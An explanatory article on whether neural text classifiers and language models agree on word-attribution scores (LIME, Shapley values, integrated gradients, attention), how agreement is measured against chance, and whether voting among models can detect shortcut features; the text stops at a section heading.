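# Do neural networks agree on which words matter, and can a majority vote among them find shortcuts?

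## Word-importance scores, shortcuts and how agreement is measured

A text classifier sorts texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. Many developers start with a neural network such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018, and train it further on labelled examples. BERT's smaller version has 110 million adjustable numbers, and researchers can't tell from looking at them why it gave a review a particular label. They therefore compute an attribution for each word, a score for how much that word contributed to one model's prediction on one text.

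Different models can get very different word-importance scores on the same text. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes letting several models vote on the important words, includes a positive, easy-to-classify review of a film about the girl detective Nancy Drew. The reviewer enjoyed the film and thought it succeeded where few films do. When Jin and colleagues applied one attribution method to several models, the top word for BERT-base was "Nancy", while "succeeded" stood out for RoBERTa-base, a retrained relative of BERT.

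How much do classifiers of nearly equal accuracy disagree in this way, and what causes the disagreement? Does a vote among several of them separate the words that bear on the label from those that merely accompany it? The second question is harder than it looks, because a vote measures only agreement, and several models can rely on the same words that merely accompany the label.

An attribution describes which words a model relied on, so "Nancy" may be a correct answer. If BERT-base relied on the name, the attribution is faithful even though the name is a bad reason for the prediction; otherwise, the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish a faulty model from a faulty method, so it matters how each method calculates its scores.

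### How the scores are computed

Write $f(x)$ for the probability that a model assigns to a label, given the text $x$. The most literal way to find out whether a word matters is to delete it and run the model again. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, does this many times over. It makes copies of the text with random subsets of the words missing, records the model's probability for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, with one weight per word. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weights $w$ are those that minimise

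$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $z$ is a thinned-out copy, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros marking which words survived in it, $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ sets how fast the influence of distant copies fades. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows only $K$ words a non-zero weight.

Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same model and text can give different scores. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 50 copies, the default in the attribution library Captum, were too few for stable scores on many of their networks, so they used 300.

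Deletion gets complicated when words work together. Suppose a model gives an empty text a 0.5 probability of being positive, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.4, and "not good" 0.1. How much did "good" contribute to that last number? Added to nothing, it raises the probability by 0.4; added to "not", it lowers it by 0.3. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the orders in which the words could arrive. Here "good" gets 0.05 and "not" gets −0.45, and the two add up to the total change of −0.4. For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

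$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present.

A 20-word sentence has about a million such subsets, so in practice everyone approximates. One approximation averages over random orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced another, Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if it has no limit on the number of words and uses a particular formula for the weighting $\pi$. LIME's own weighting, a rule of thumb, does not yield them.

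A word can be treated as "absent" by putting a neutral filler in its place or by averaging over the words that could plausibly stand there given the rest of the sentence. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that replacing absent features with reference values gives the same result as conditioning on the remaining features only when the features are independent of one another. Words in a sentence depend on one another, so the two methods can give different scores.

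Gradient methods score words using the network's derivatives instead of deleting any text. BERT converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and computes its output from the embeddings using differentiable operations. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when one of those numbers, $x_i$, changes slightly. Many researchers multiply the gradient by $x_i$, just as one would multiply a coefficient by a feature's value in a linear model.

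Either way, the result is one score per embedding dimension, and researchers must combine these into one score per word. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) examines two common ways to do this, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They can give very different results. For example, a word with dimension scores of 3 and −3 has a mean of 0 and a norm of about 4.2.

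Plain gradients have a worse problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A network's output can also be flat when its confidence is already high.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

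$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the formula gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of its value.

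Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller of the two all along the straight path. Shapley values split the change evenly because raising either variable alone leaves the function at 0. Neither answer is wrong, because the two methods define importance differently. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method defines importance through some choice of baseline, path, perturbation or meaning of absence, and that many disagreements between methods come from those choices.

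Attention weights need the least extra computation of these scores, because the network computes them anyway. They determine how strongly each position in the text draws on every other position. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) uses the weights in BERT's final layer for the first token, whose representation goes on to the classifier, averaged over the layer's 12 parallel attention "heads". Researchers dispute whether such weights are attributions at all. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention alone gives an incomplete picture of a recurrent network with attention, because an input can also influence the output through the network's memory.

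BERT and related models split rare words into pieces ("ailments" becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents"), so the piece scores must be combined to give each word a score. Different models may also split the same word differently. Researchers combine the scores in at least three ways. *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, and Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, sums them, which keeps the Shapley property that the scores add up to the change in the prediction. The choice can change how words rank. If the three pieces of "ailments" score 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the word gets 0.3 by summing, 0.2 by taking the maximum and 0.1 by averaging. A one-piece word with a score of 0.15 then ranks below "ailments" under the first two rules and above it under the third.

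### Shortcuts and genuine words

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, so a classifier that relies on it fails on other data. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the name of the director Steven Spielberg as an example. Many of his films got good reviews, so his name goes with positive labels, but it doesn't make a review positive. Wang and Culotta trained a simple word-counting classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at its weights. "Enjoyable", "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" had strongly positive weights. "Boring" and "failure" had negative weights, as did "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, which was more strongly negative than "failure".

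Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. Two people sorted words for them by this definition and agreed about 96% of the time. The definition also suggests testing a word by finding two sentences that differ only in that word and checking whether their labels differ. Two sentences in their data have very similar openings, but the one with "refreshing" is positive and the one with "rare" is negative. "Under the direction of" is positive whether the next word is "spielberg" or "kevin".

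Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, because the test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same coincidences. A model that has learned to treat "Spielberg" as a sign of praise, for example, may misread a negative review of one of his films. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey mainly of models with under a billion parameters, cites a fall of more than 20% in BERT-base's accuracy when the test data come from a different distribution.

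Numbers can be shortcuts too. Some reviewers on the film site IMDB write their rating into the text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a procedure that makes small edits to a review until the predicted label flips. To turn a review positive, the edits removed "4/10" far more often than its frequency would suggest; to turn one negative, they removed "10/10" and "8/10". A classifier like this may ignore everything else the reviewer wrote. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) accordingly uses these ratings as a known shortcut, and counts how often an attribution method places one among a review's top five words. (The case is less clean than Spielberg, since a human reader would take "4/10" as a verdict as well. It counts as a shortcut if the task is to judge the prose.)

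The most studied examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind. Workers often used a negation to write the contradiction. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she is not taking money for any of them. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), 58.4% of the SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, where chance would give 33.3%. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

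Negation also shows why a fixed list of bad words can't identify shortcuts. In the bamboo example, "not" does create the contradiction, and in a film review, "not good" is genuine evidence. "Not" is a shortcut in SNLI because a model can rely on it without using the premise.

Some shortcuts are specific to one model, as "Nancy" may be to BERT-base. A shared shortcut is one that most of the models trained on a dataset have learned. There is good reason to expect shared shortcuts, because the models all train on data containing the same coincidences. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that their premise-blind classifier got right and pairs it got wrong, and tested three networks of different designs that were given the premise. All three scored between 92% and 94% on the first group and between 69% and 73% on the second. The second group may be harder for other reasons,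 but we would expect similar drops if all three networks had picked up the same cues.

### Putting a number on agreement

Most comparisons for text begin with a top-k list, the k words with the highest attributions for a given model and method. (Lai and colleagues, like many others, rank by absolute value, so that strong evidence against the label counts as important too.) The Jaccard similarity of two lists $A$ and $B$ is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

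$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 to 1, but it doesn't rise evenly with the number of shared words. Two top-5 lists that share one word have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11. Lists that share three words have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than their plain overlap of 60%. Some papers report plain overlap, so one has to convert their figures before comparing them.

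Lai and colleagues list the ten most important words for several models on one restaurant review. The attention-weight lists for BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) share five words: "ingredients", "relatively", "quick", "enough" and "me". Their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. BERT's own lists for that review, one from attention weights and one from LIME, share only "enough", for a similarity of 0.05.

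Whether 0.33 is high depends on the length of the text. Two lists of k words drawn at random from a text of n different words share k²/n words on average. For top-5 lists from a 20-word sentence, that is 25/20 = 1.25 words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 1.25/8.75, or about 0.14. (The exact average similarity is slightly higher, 0.15.) For a review of 230 words, all assumed to be different, the average overlap is 0.11 words and the similarity is about 0.01. A similarity of 0.14 is therefore no better than chance in the sentence but thirteen times the chance level in the review. Lai and colleagues plot a random baseline next to their results for this reason, and results without one are hard to interpret.

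Random drawing is also a lenient standard. Suppose only ten of the twenty words carry any content, and both models have learned to ignore the others, such as "the" and "of". Two random picks of five from the ten content words share 2.5 words on average, a similarity of 0.33, even though the models agree only on which words to ignore.

The choice of k matters too. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) reports that with k at 5 or 10, a few terms dominated and the similarity varied more from pair to pair, while lists of 50 or 100 filled up with function words. It uses 20, which is reasonable for medical abstracts but would be meaningless for a 20-word sentence, because every list would contain every word.

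Jaccard similarity ignores order. Two models that rank the same five words in exactly opposite order have a similarity of 1. Rank correlation catches the difference. The usual version, Spearman's, compares the rank of each word in the two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed orderings and, on average, 0 for unrelated ones, whatever the length of the text. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses it alongside a simpler measure, pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order. Unrelated orderings agree on half the pairs on average.

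Rank correlation works well for tables with a dozen columns. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, uses it on such data and treats anything below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. It works less well for long texts such as reviews, where most words have scores close to zero and their order is largely noise. LIME sets many scores to exactly zero, so those words have no order at all. Lai and colleagues chose top-k lists partly because of these zeros, and partly because people who ask for an explanation see a short list of words.

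### Three sources of disagreement

Two attributions for the same text can differ for three reasons. The models may have different architectures, which here includes size and pre-training, since BERT and RoBERTa differ in those too. The models may also come from different training runs. Retraining the same architecture on the same data with a new random seed produces a different network, because the run starts from different random numbers and usually uses the examples in a different order. Finally, the attribution methods may differ. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, treat the skew in an explanation as the product of all three, and measure the variation between seeds separately from the variation between methods.

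To attribute disagreement to one of these causes, a study has to hold the other two fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that integrated gradients is applied to one trained BERT and one trained RoBERTa, and their top-5 lists have an average similarity of 0.30. This doesn't show that the architectures favor different words, because the two networks also come from different training runs. The study would also need to measure the similarity between reruns of the same architecture. If two reruns of BERT reach only 0.32 with each other, architecture explains almost none of the disagreement, but if they reach 0.80, it explains much of it.

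In a controlled comparison, Müller and colleagues trained 20 networks on a news dataset, changing only the initial random numbers and keeping the architecture, the data and the order of the training examples fixed. They selected the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best one's. This is a practical stand-in for the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given class whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. They compared two networks only on texts to which both gave the same label, because an attribution explains one particular label, and the words that support "sports" should differ from those that support "business" even in a single network. To compare attribution methods, they held the network fixed and changed the method. They also ran the same method on the same network repeatedly, because LIME and Kernel SHAP give different scores from run to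 run when the number of samples is too small, and that noise would otherwise look like a difference between models.

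## Comparisons between different model families

Comparisons between different kinds of model are rarely that well controlled. In 2019 Lai and colleagues trained five classifiers on each of three datasets. Two were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which give each word a fixed weight and add up the weights of the words in a text. They differed only in whether an L1 or L2 penalty kept the weights small. The other three were XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, BERT, and an LSTM with attention. The datasets were 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST), and 1,200 reviews that the classifiers had to sort into genuine TripAdvisor reviews and fakes written by crowd workers.

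Each model comes with an importance score of its own. For an SVM it is the size of a word's weight, for XGBoost the average drop in training loss when a tree splits on the word, and for the two neural networks the attention weights. With these built-in scores, the top-10 lists on Yelp had the following average Jaccard similarities:

| | SVM (L1) | XGBoost | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (L2) | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
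| SVM (L1) | | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| XGBoost | | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | | | | 0.21 |

A similarity of 0.76 means that the two SVMs share almost nine of their ten top words. At 0.18, an SVM and BERT share about three. The two neural networks are no more similar to each other than the LSTM is to an SVM, so the words that models favor don't divide them neatly into neural networks and simpler models.

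The built-in scores also differ in kind, which makes the table hard to interpret. An SVM gives "fresh" the same weight in every review, whereas the word's attention weight in BERT depends on the rest of the text. A low similarity between the two could therefore come from the models or from the scores. When Lai and colleagues applied LIME to both the SVM and the LSTM, the similarity was higher than with the built-in scores on all three datasets and at every list length. They suggest this is because LIME uses only a model's predictions, not its internal workings. On Yelp, though, the similarity still didn't rise much above 0.4. The SVM and XGBoost also remained closer to each other than either was to the LSTM, regardless of method.

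In one restaurant review, the SVM's and BERT's top-10 lists share only "quick" when built-in scores are used, and BERT's list includes a full stop. With LIME, the lists share "fresh", "favorite" and "and". "Fresh" and "favorite" are plausible reasons for calling a review positive, but "and" is not. In general, LIME and SHAP (the Shapley approximations from Lundberg and Lee) brought the mix of parts of speech among the top words closer to that of ordinary text, so some of the added agreement may be on common words.

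The models mostly disagreed even on the most important word or two. Similarity was not much higher for short lists than for long ones, and on SST the top one or two words of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random picks would.

Two models did not reliably share more important words on texts they labeled the same way. On SST, the SVM and the LSTM generally shared more words when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed. But they shared fewer on the fake reviews with every method Lai and colleagues used, and fewer on Yelp with LIME. This can happen because the lists also include words that count against the label, so two models can use the same words, weigh them differently and predict opposite labels.

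These five models also differed in accuracy. On SST, XGBoost classified 75.9% of the sentences correctly and BERT 92.2%. To do so much better, BERT presumably uses words, or combinations of words, that XGBoost misses. The Yelp results are more relevant to classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, since accuracy there ranged only from 88.8% to 95.5%.

### Overlap among transformers

Jin and colleagues compared models that are much more alike. All are transformers, the attention-based design that BERT uses. They took each model's top five words on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, and on the long film reviews of IMDB, and measured how often the lists of four models overlapped:

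| | LIME | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, all four models | 26.7% | 18.5% | 14.2% |
| SST-2, some of the models | 83.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| IMDB, all four models | 8.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| IMDB, some of the models | 81.4% | 74.6% | 81.3% |

They concluded that few words matter to every model but that the models' important words still overlap meaningfully, and they gave this as their reason for letting several models vote.

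It is hard to tell what the percentages count, because the caption and the text describe them differently. In the caption, they are the ratio of duplicated words among the top five. In the text, Jin and colleagues counted the instances in which all four models had at least one word in common, which would make them percentages of texts. The caption also defines partial overlap as overlap between "two or more models, but not every model", while the text defines it as overlap between two models at a time. Under the caption's definition, the two kinds of overlap exclude each other, so as shares of the same total they couldn't add up to more than 100%. But for SST-2 they add up to 110.6% with LIME and 101.7% with integrated gradients.

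Jin and colleagues give no chance level, and the chance level depends on which definition they used. If the figures are percentages of texts, 14% to 27% is roughly two to three and a half times chance, because four random top-5 lists from a 20-word sentence have a word in common about 8% of the time. If they are percentages of the distinct words on the four lists, random lists would give about 0.6%, and the same results would be 25 to 47 times chance.

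Relative to chance, the models agree far more on the IMDB reviews than on the sentences, if the figures are percentages of texts. Jin and colleagues point out that the overlap is especially low on IMDB, at 7% to 9%. Four random top-5 lists from a review of 230 different words, however, have a word in common only about 0.005% of the time, so the models' overlap is more than a thousand times chance.

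The partial overlap on SST-2 is 83% to 85%. If this is the share of cases in which two models have any top word in common, it is barely above chance, because two random top-5 lists from a 20-word sentence share at least one word 81% of the time. For a 230-word review, chance is about 10%, so the 75% to 81% overlap on reviews would be real agreement.

Jin and colleagues also sorted the top five words by part of speech. The table gives the percentage of each model's top words in each category.

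| Dataset | Model | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives and adverbs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 50.9 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| SST-2 | BERT-large | 48.6 | 2.3 | 35.1 | 14.0 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 67.9 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 | BART-base | 35.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| SST-2 | T5-base | 25.5 | 40.1 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| IMDB | BERT-base | 22.6 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 49.2 |
| IMDB | BERT-large | 28.4 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
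| IMDB | RoBERTa-large | 46.7 | 16.0 | 29.1 | 8.2 |
| IMDB | BART-base | 26.8 | 11.3 | 24.9 | 37.0 |
| IMDB | T5-base | 6.0 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 51.1 |

The differences are large. On IMDB, nouns make up 47% of the top words for RoBERTa-large and 6% for T5-base. Jin and colleagues write in an appendix that all the models favored nouns on SST-2 except T5-base, which favored verbs. They also found that the "others" on IMDB include determiners (such as "the"), numerals and question words (such as "who") in similar proportions. Surprisingly, such words make up half of BERT-base's top five. Some of the numerals could be ratings like "8/10", but the scores for "the" and "who" may be mostly noise.

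However, we can't tell whether half is a lot, because the CoBA table doesn't show the parts of speech of all words for comparison, as Lai and colleagues' plot did for their test set. "Others" may well make up half of all the words in an IMDB review.

It is also unclear which models the overlap figures describe. In the appendix, Jin and colleagues list BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT for both the overlap and part-of-speech analyses, but the part-of-speech table has rows for BART-base and T5-base instead of DistilBERT. The choice could matter a good deal, because DistilBERT is a compressed BERT trained to imitate the original. A group with DistilBERT would have three versions of BERT among its four models, and they would probably overlap more than a group that includes T5.

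Jin and colleagues report no overlap between reruns of one model, so some of these differences may come from the training runs rather than the architectures.

### High agreement among 67 language models

A much larger comparison from October 2026 found high agreement, though of a different quantity. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, examined 67 open language models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. These models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text instead of sorting texts into categories. The researchers ran them on 850 documents from 17 kinds of source and measured how much attention each token received from the model as a whole:

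$$a_s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h}\sum_{t \ge s} A^{(h)}_{s,t}\,\bigl\lVert W_O^{(h)} v_s \bigr\rVert .$$

$A^{(h)}_{s,t}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to token $s$ when the model processes position $t$. The second factor is the size of the vector that the head passes on from token $s$, so attention to a token counts for little if that vector is small. $Z$ makes the scores sum to 1. The sum runs over every head in every layer and over every later position, whereas Lai and colleagues used only one position in BERT's last layer.

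Different models split texts into different tokens, so Maiorca and colleagues gave each token's score to all of its characters and compared the characters' ranks. They also subtracted the average for each part of the document, since models might otherwise agree just because early tokens get more attention. The rank correlation between one model and the average of the other 66 was 0.867. It was only 0.015 when they compared a model with the average for a different document, so the agreement depends on the particular text. Removing punctuation and spaces raised the correlation slightly, to 0.873, so they don't explain the agreement either.

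Unlike the classifier comparisons, this one has a rerun ceiling, measured with ten copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, that differed only in their pretraining seed. Pairs of these copies correlated at 0.900 on average, compared with 0.761 for pairs of different models from the 67. The ceiling is lower for smaller models. A copy of the 14-million-parameter Pythia correlated at 0.781 with the average of the other nine copies, compared with 0.942 for the 410-million-parameter version.

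Architecture seems to account for little of the gap. Models with the same architecture from different labs correlated at 0.788, and models from different labs with different data and tokenizers at 0.755. The difference is smaller than the usual spread among pairs of either kind.

Language models agree better than classifiers' top-5 lists do partly because the two studies use different statistics. A rank correlation measures agreement across thousands of characters, including all the unimportant ones, while the overlap between top-5 lists depends on small differences among the highest scores. If two models' scores for the words of a 230-word review follow bell curves and have a rank correlation of 0.76, the models will share on average only two of their top five words, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.25.

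The task also differs. At every position, a language model has to give a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and two good models will give similar probabilities. A two-label classifier gives one number for the whole text, so it has much more freedom in which words it relies on. In the Nancy Drew review, a model could reach the right label from "enjoyed" alone or from "succeeded" alone.

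Maiorca and colleagues proved that two models must distribute influence over the input tokens in similar ways if the models are smooth enough and their next-token scores stay close even when the input changes slightly. A token's influence is how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in its embedding. The proof also assumes that each prediction depends on the latest token and that the influence of earlier tokens fades with distance. Two classifiers that merely give the same labels don't meet the condition on scores.

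The theorem covers influence, and the link from influence to attention is empirical. In one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two had a rank correlation of 0.635. But there is some evidence that the shared pattern comes from predicting text well. At the start of training, Pythia-410M's attention was almost uncorrelated with that of four finished models. The correlation began to rise only once Pythia predicted text better than a simple table of token pairs, and it reached 0.84 by the end. Mamba models have no attention, yet their influence scores matched the other models' average attention almost as well as Qwen's did (0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50).

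Even among language models, agreement falls when the scores are closer to those used to explain classifiers. Maiorca and colleagues computed gradient-times-input scores on 16 of the models for the token that actually came next. Scores from two models correlated at 0.477, compared with 0.765 for a simpler version of the attention score. Most of the 16 models came from two families, so the figures might be different for a more varied group.

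Shared attention also doesn't show that the models agree about meaning. On random tokens, Pythia models still agreed at about 0.60, compared with 0.83 on real text, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the random texts covered fewer characters. In English prose, a word's grammatical role predicted its attention better than its frequency, position or predictability did. A name like "Spielberg" could get a lot of attention from all 67 models because of its grammatical role, whether or not a classifier would count it as praise.

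A model's correlation with a single other model was 0.76, but its correlation with the average of five others was 0.84. Beyond about twenty models, the gain was negligible. This matters for voting because averaging removes the quirks of individual models but can't remove a tendency they all share.

### Attribution methods that suit some architectures better than others

Using one attribution method for every model looks like a way to make the comparison fair. It does so only if the method works equally well on each of them. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested this on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighboring words. They rated each method with five tests. One measured how well the scores matched the words that people had marked as important, and another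 how far the model's performance fell as the researchers masked the highest-scoring words. Averaged over the five tests and scaled from 0 to 1, some of the results on film reviews were:

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.604 | 0.572 | 0.233 |
| Occlusion (blanking one word at a time) | 0.323 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| Random scores | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.343 |

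LIME did well on BERT but worse than random scores on the LSTM. Occlusion did the reverse. A low overlap between the two models under LIME could therefore mean only that its list of important words for the LSTM was bad. Part of the problem may be that the LSTM classified these long reviews poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of 0.567 compared with BERT's 0.856. LIME did much better on the LSTM on the other two datasets, which have shorter texts. The gradient method worked on all three architectures, so it is a safer choice for comparing them.

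One of the five tests checks whether two models that process a text similarly also get similar attributions. Atanasova and colleagues ran it only on models with the same architecture, because they expected different architectures to have different reasons for their predictions. That expectation is reasonable, but the study therefore doesn't measure how much the architectures disagree.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found that even among gradient methods, the best one can depend on the architecture. They judged attributions by grammar. For example, after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a model that predicts "are" should rely more on the plural "companies" than on the singular "Europe". On newspaper sentences, integrated gradients passed this test most often for an LSTM (82% of cases, compared with 78% for SmoothGrad, which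 averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input). For a transformer, SmoothGrad did better, passing in 84% of cases compared with 73% for integrated gradients.

In their second experiment, Ding and Koehn trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate the original, with a procedure based on the one behind DistilBERT, and correlated the two models' attributions. When the transformer predicted the right verb form, the correlation was 0.58 with SmoothGrad and 0.24 with integrated gradients. For the LSTM, it was 0.24 with SmoothGrad and 0.55 with integrated gradients. Someone comparing the transformer with its copy would therefore conclude that they rely on fairly similar words or on quite different ones, depending on the method. We don't know which is true, because the copy had only 4 layers to the original's 16 and may have reached the same predictions in a different way. Ding and Koehn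 advise against assuming that conclusions about a method in one model configuration hold in another.

For the same reason, we cannot tell how much of the 0.18 between an SVM and BERT is due to architecture. The two models also differ in pretraining, accuracy and type of score, and neither Lai and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report how much two runs of the same network differ. The 67-model study includes that baseline, but for attention in language models, where there is no label to explain.

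High similarity wouldn't show that the shared words are good reasons for a prediction either. The two SVMs in the Yelp experiment had almost the same top words because they are nearly the same model trained on the same reviews. Two word-counting classifiers trained on Wang and Culotta's film reviews would very likely agree about "Spielberg" for the same reason.

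## Experiments that change only the training run or the attribution method

Most comparisons between architectures lack a baseline, the similarity between reruns of the same model.

### Reruns of one text classifier

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured this baseline for BERT, RoBERTa and their compressed versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. They gave each pretrained network a "head", two new layers that turn the network's output into a label. They trained every classifier twice, starting the head from different random numbers each time. The four datasets were financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies labeled by profession.

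The two versions of a classifier gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and Zafar and colleagues compared attributions only on those texts. They took the top quarter of each text's tokens, which is about five in an SST-2 sentence and 57 in an IMDB review. The chance level is a Jaccard similarity of about 14%, as with top-5 lists from a 20-word sentence. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of network and dataset. Its last column compares the trained classifier with a copy that has a random, untrained head.

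| Method | Two trained heads | Trained and untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

A similarity of 56% means that the two lists share about 72% of their tokens, and 65% means that they share about 79%. So the reruns agree far better than chance, but about 21% to 28% of the "important" tokens depend on the random start.

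Agreement varies widely between sentences. For an SST-2 sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", both versions of a classifier predicted a positive label, but their top six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn". One list included both pieces of "deftly", while the other had "substance" and "coloring" instead. For another positive sentence, about an "infectious cultural fable", the two lists were identical, and both included the word "an".

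Full retraining would probably produce more disagreement than this. Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two layers of each pretrained network, so the two versions shared most of their layers. They also trained only one pair per combination, so any single figure could be quite inaccurate.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods fail a robustness test, because two "functionally equivalent" models should get the same attributions. But the models are equivalent only in that they give most complete texts the same label. Their outputs may still differ when a word is missing. Integrated gradients provably assign identical scores to two networks that give identical outputs on every input. So if these scores differ, the networks' outputs must differ on some inputs, and the attributions may be faithful to both networks.

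With plain gradients, a trained classifier resembles one with an untrained head as closely as it resembles its own rerun, so the 68% similarity between reruns is not evidence that they learned to use the same words. That similarity could come entirely from the pretrained network below the head, which also determines how strongly each token affects the output. With SHAP, the similarity falls from 65% to 29% when the head is untrained, so most of the agreement between reruns depends on training.

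One likely reason for the difference is the sign of the scores. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm for the gradient methods, which drops the distinction between evidence for a label and evidence against it, whereas SHAP keeps that distinction. If a random head associates "boring" with the positive label, SHAP moves the word to the other end of the ranking, while the size of its gradient may hardly change. This seems to have happened on SST-2, where BERT with an untrained head got only 21% of the labels right. Reversing its answers would have given 79% accuracy, so the "untrained" classifier used in the comparison was already tracking sentiment, but with the labels swapped.

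A method can also rank words consistently across reruns and still be worse than others at finding the words that decide a model's label. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance until BERT's label on SST-2 changed. This took 22% of the tokens with SHAP's ranking, 38% with integrated gradients, 50% with plain gradients and 61% in random order. Plain gradients had the most stable rankings across reruns but were the worst of the three methods at finding the decisive words.

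### Two hundred reruns

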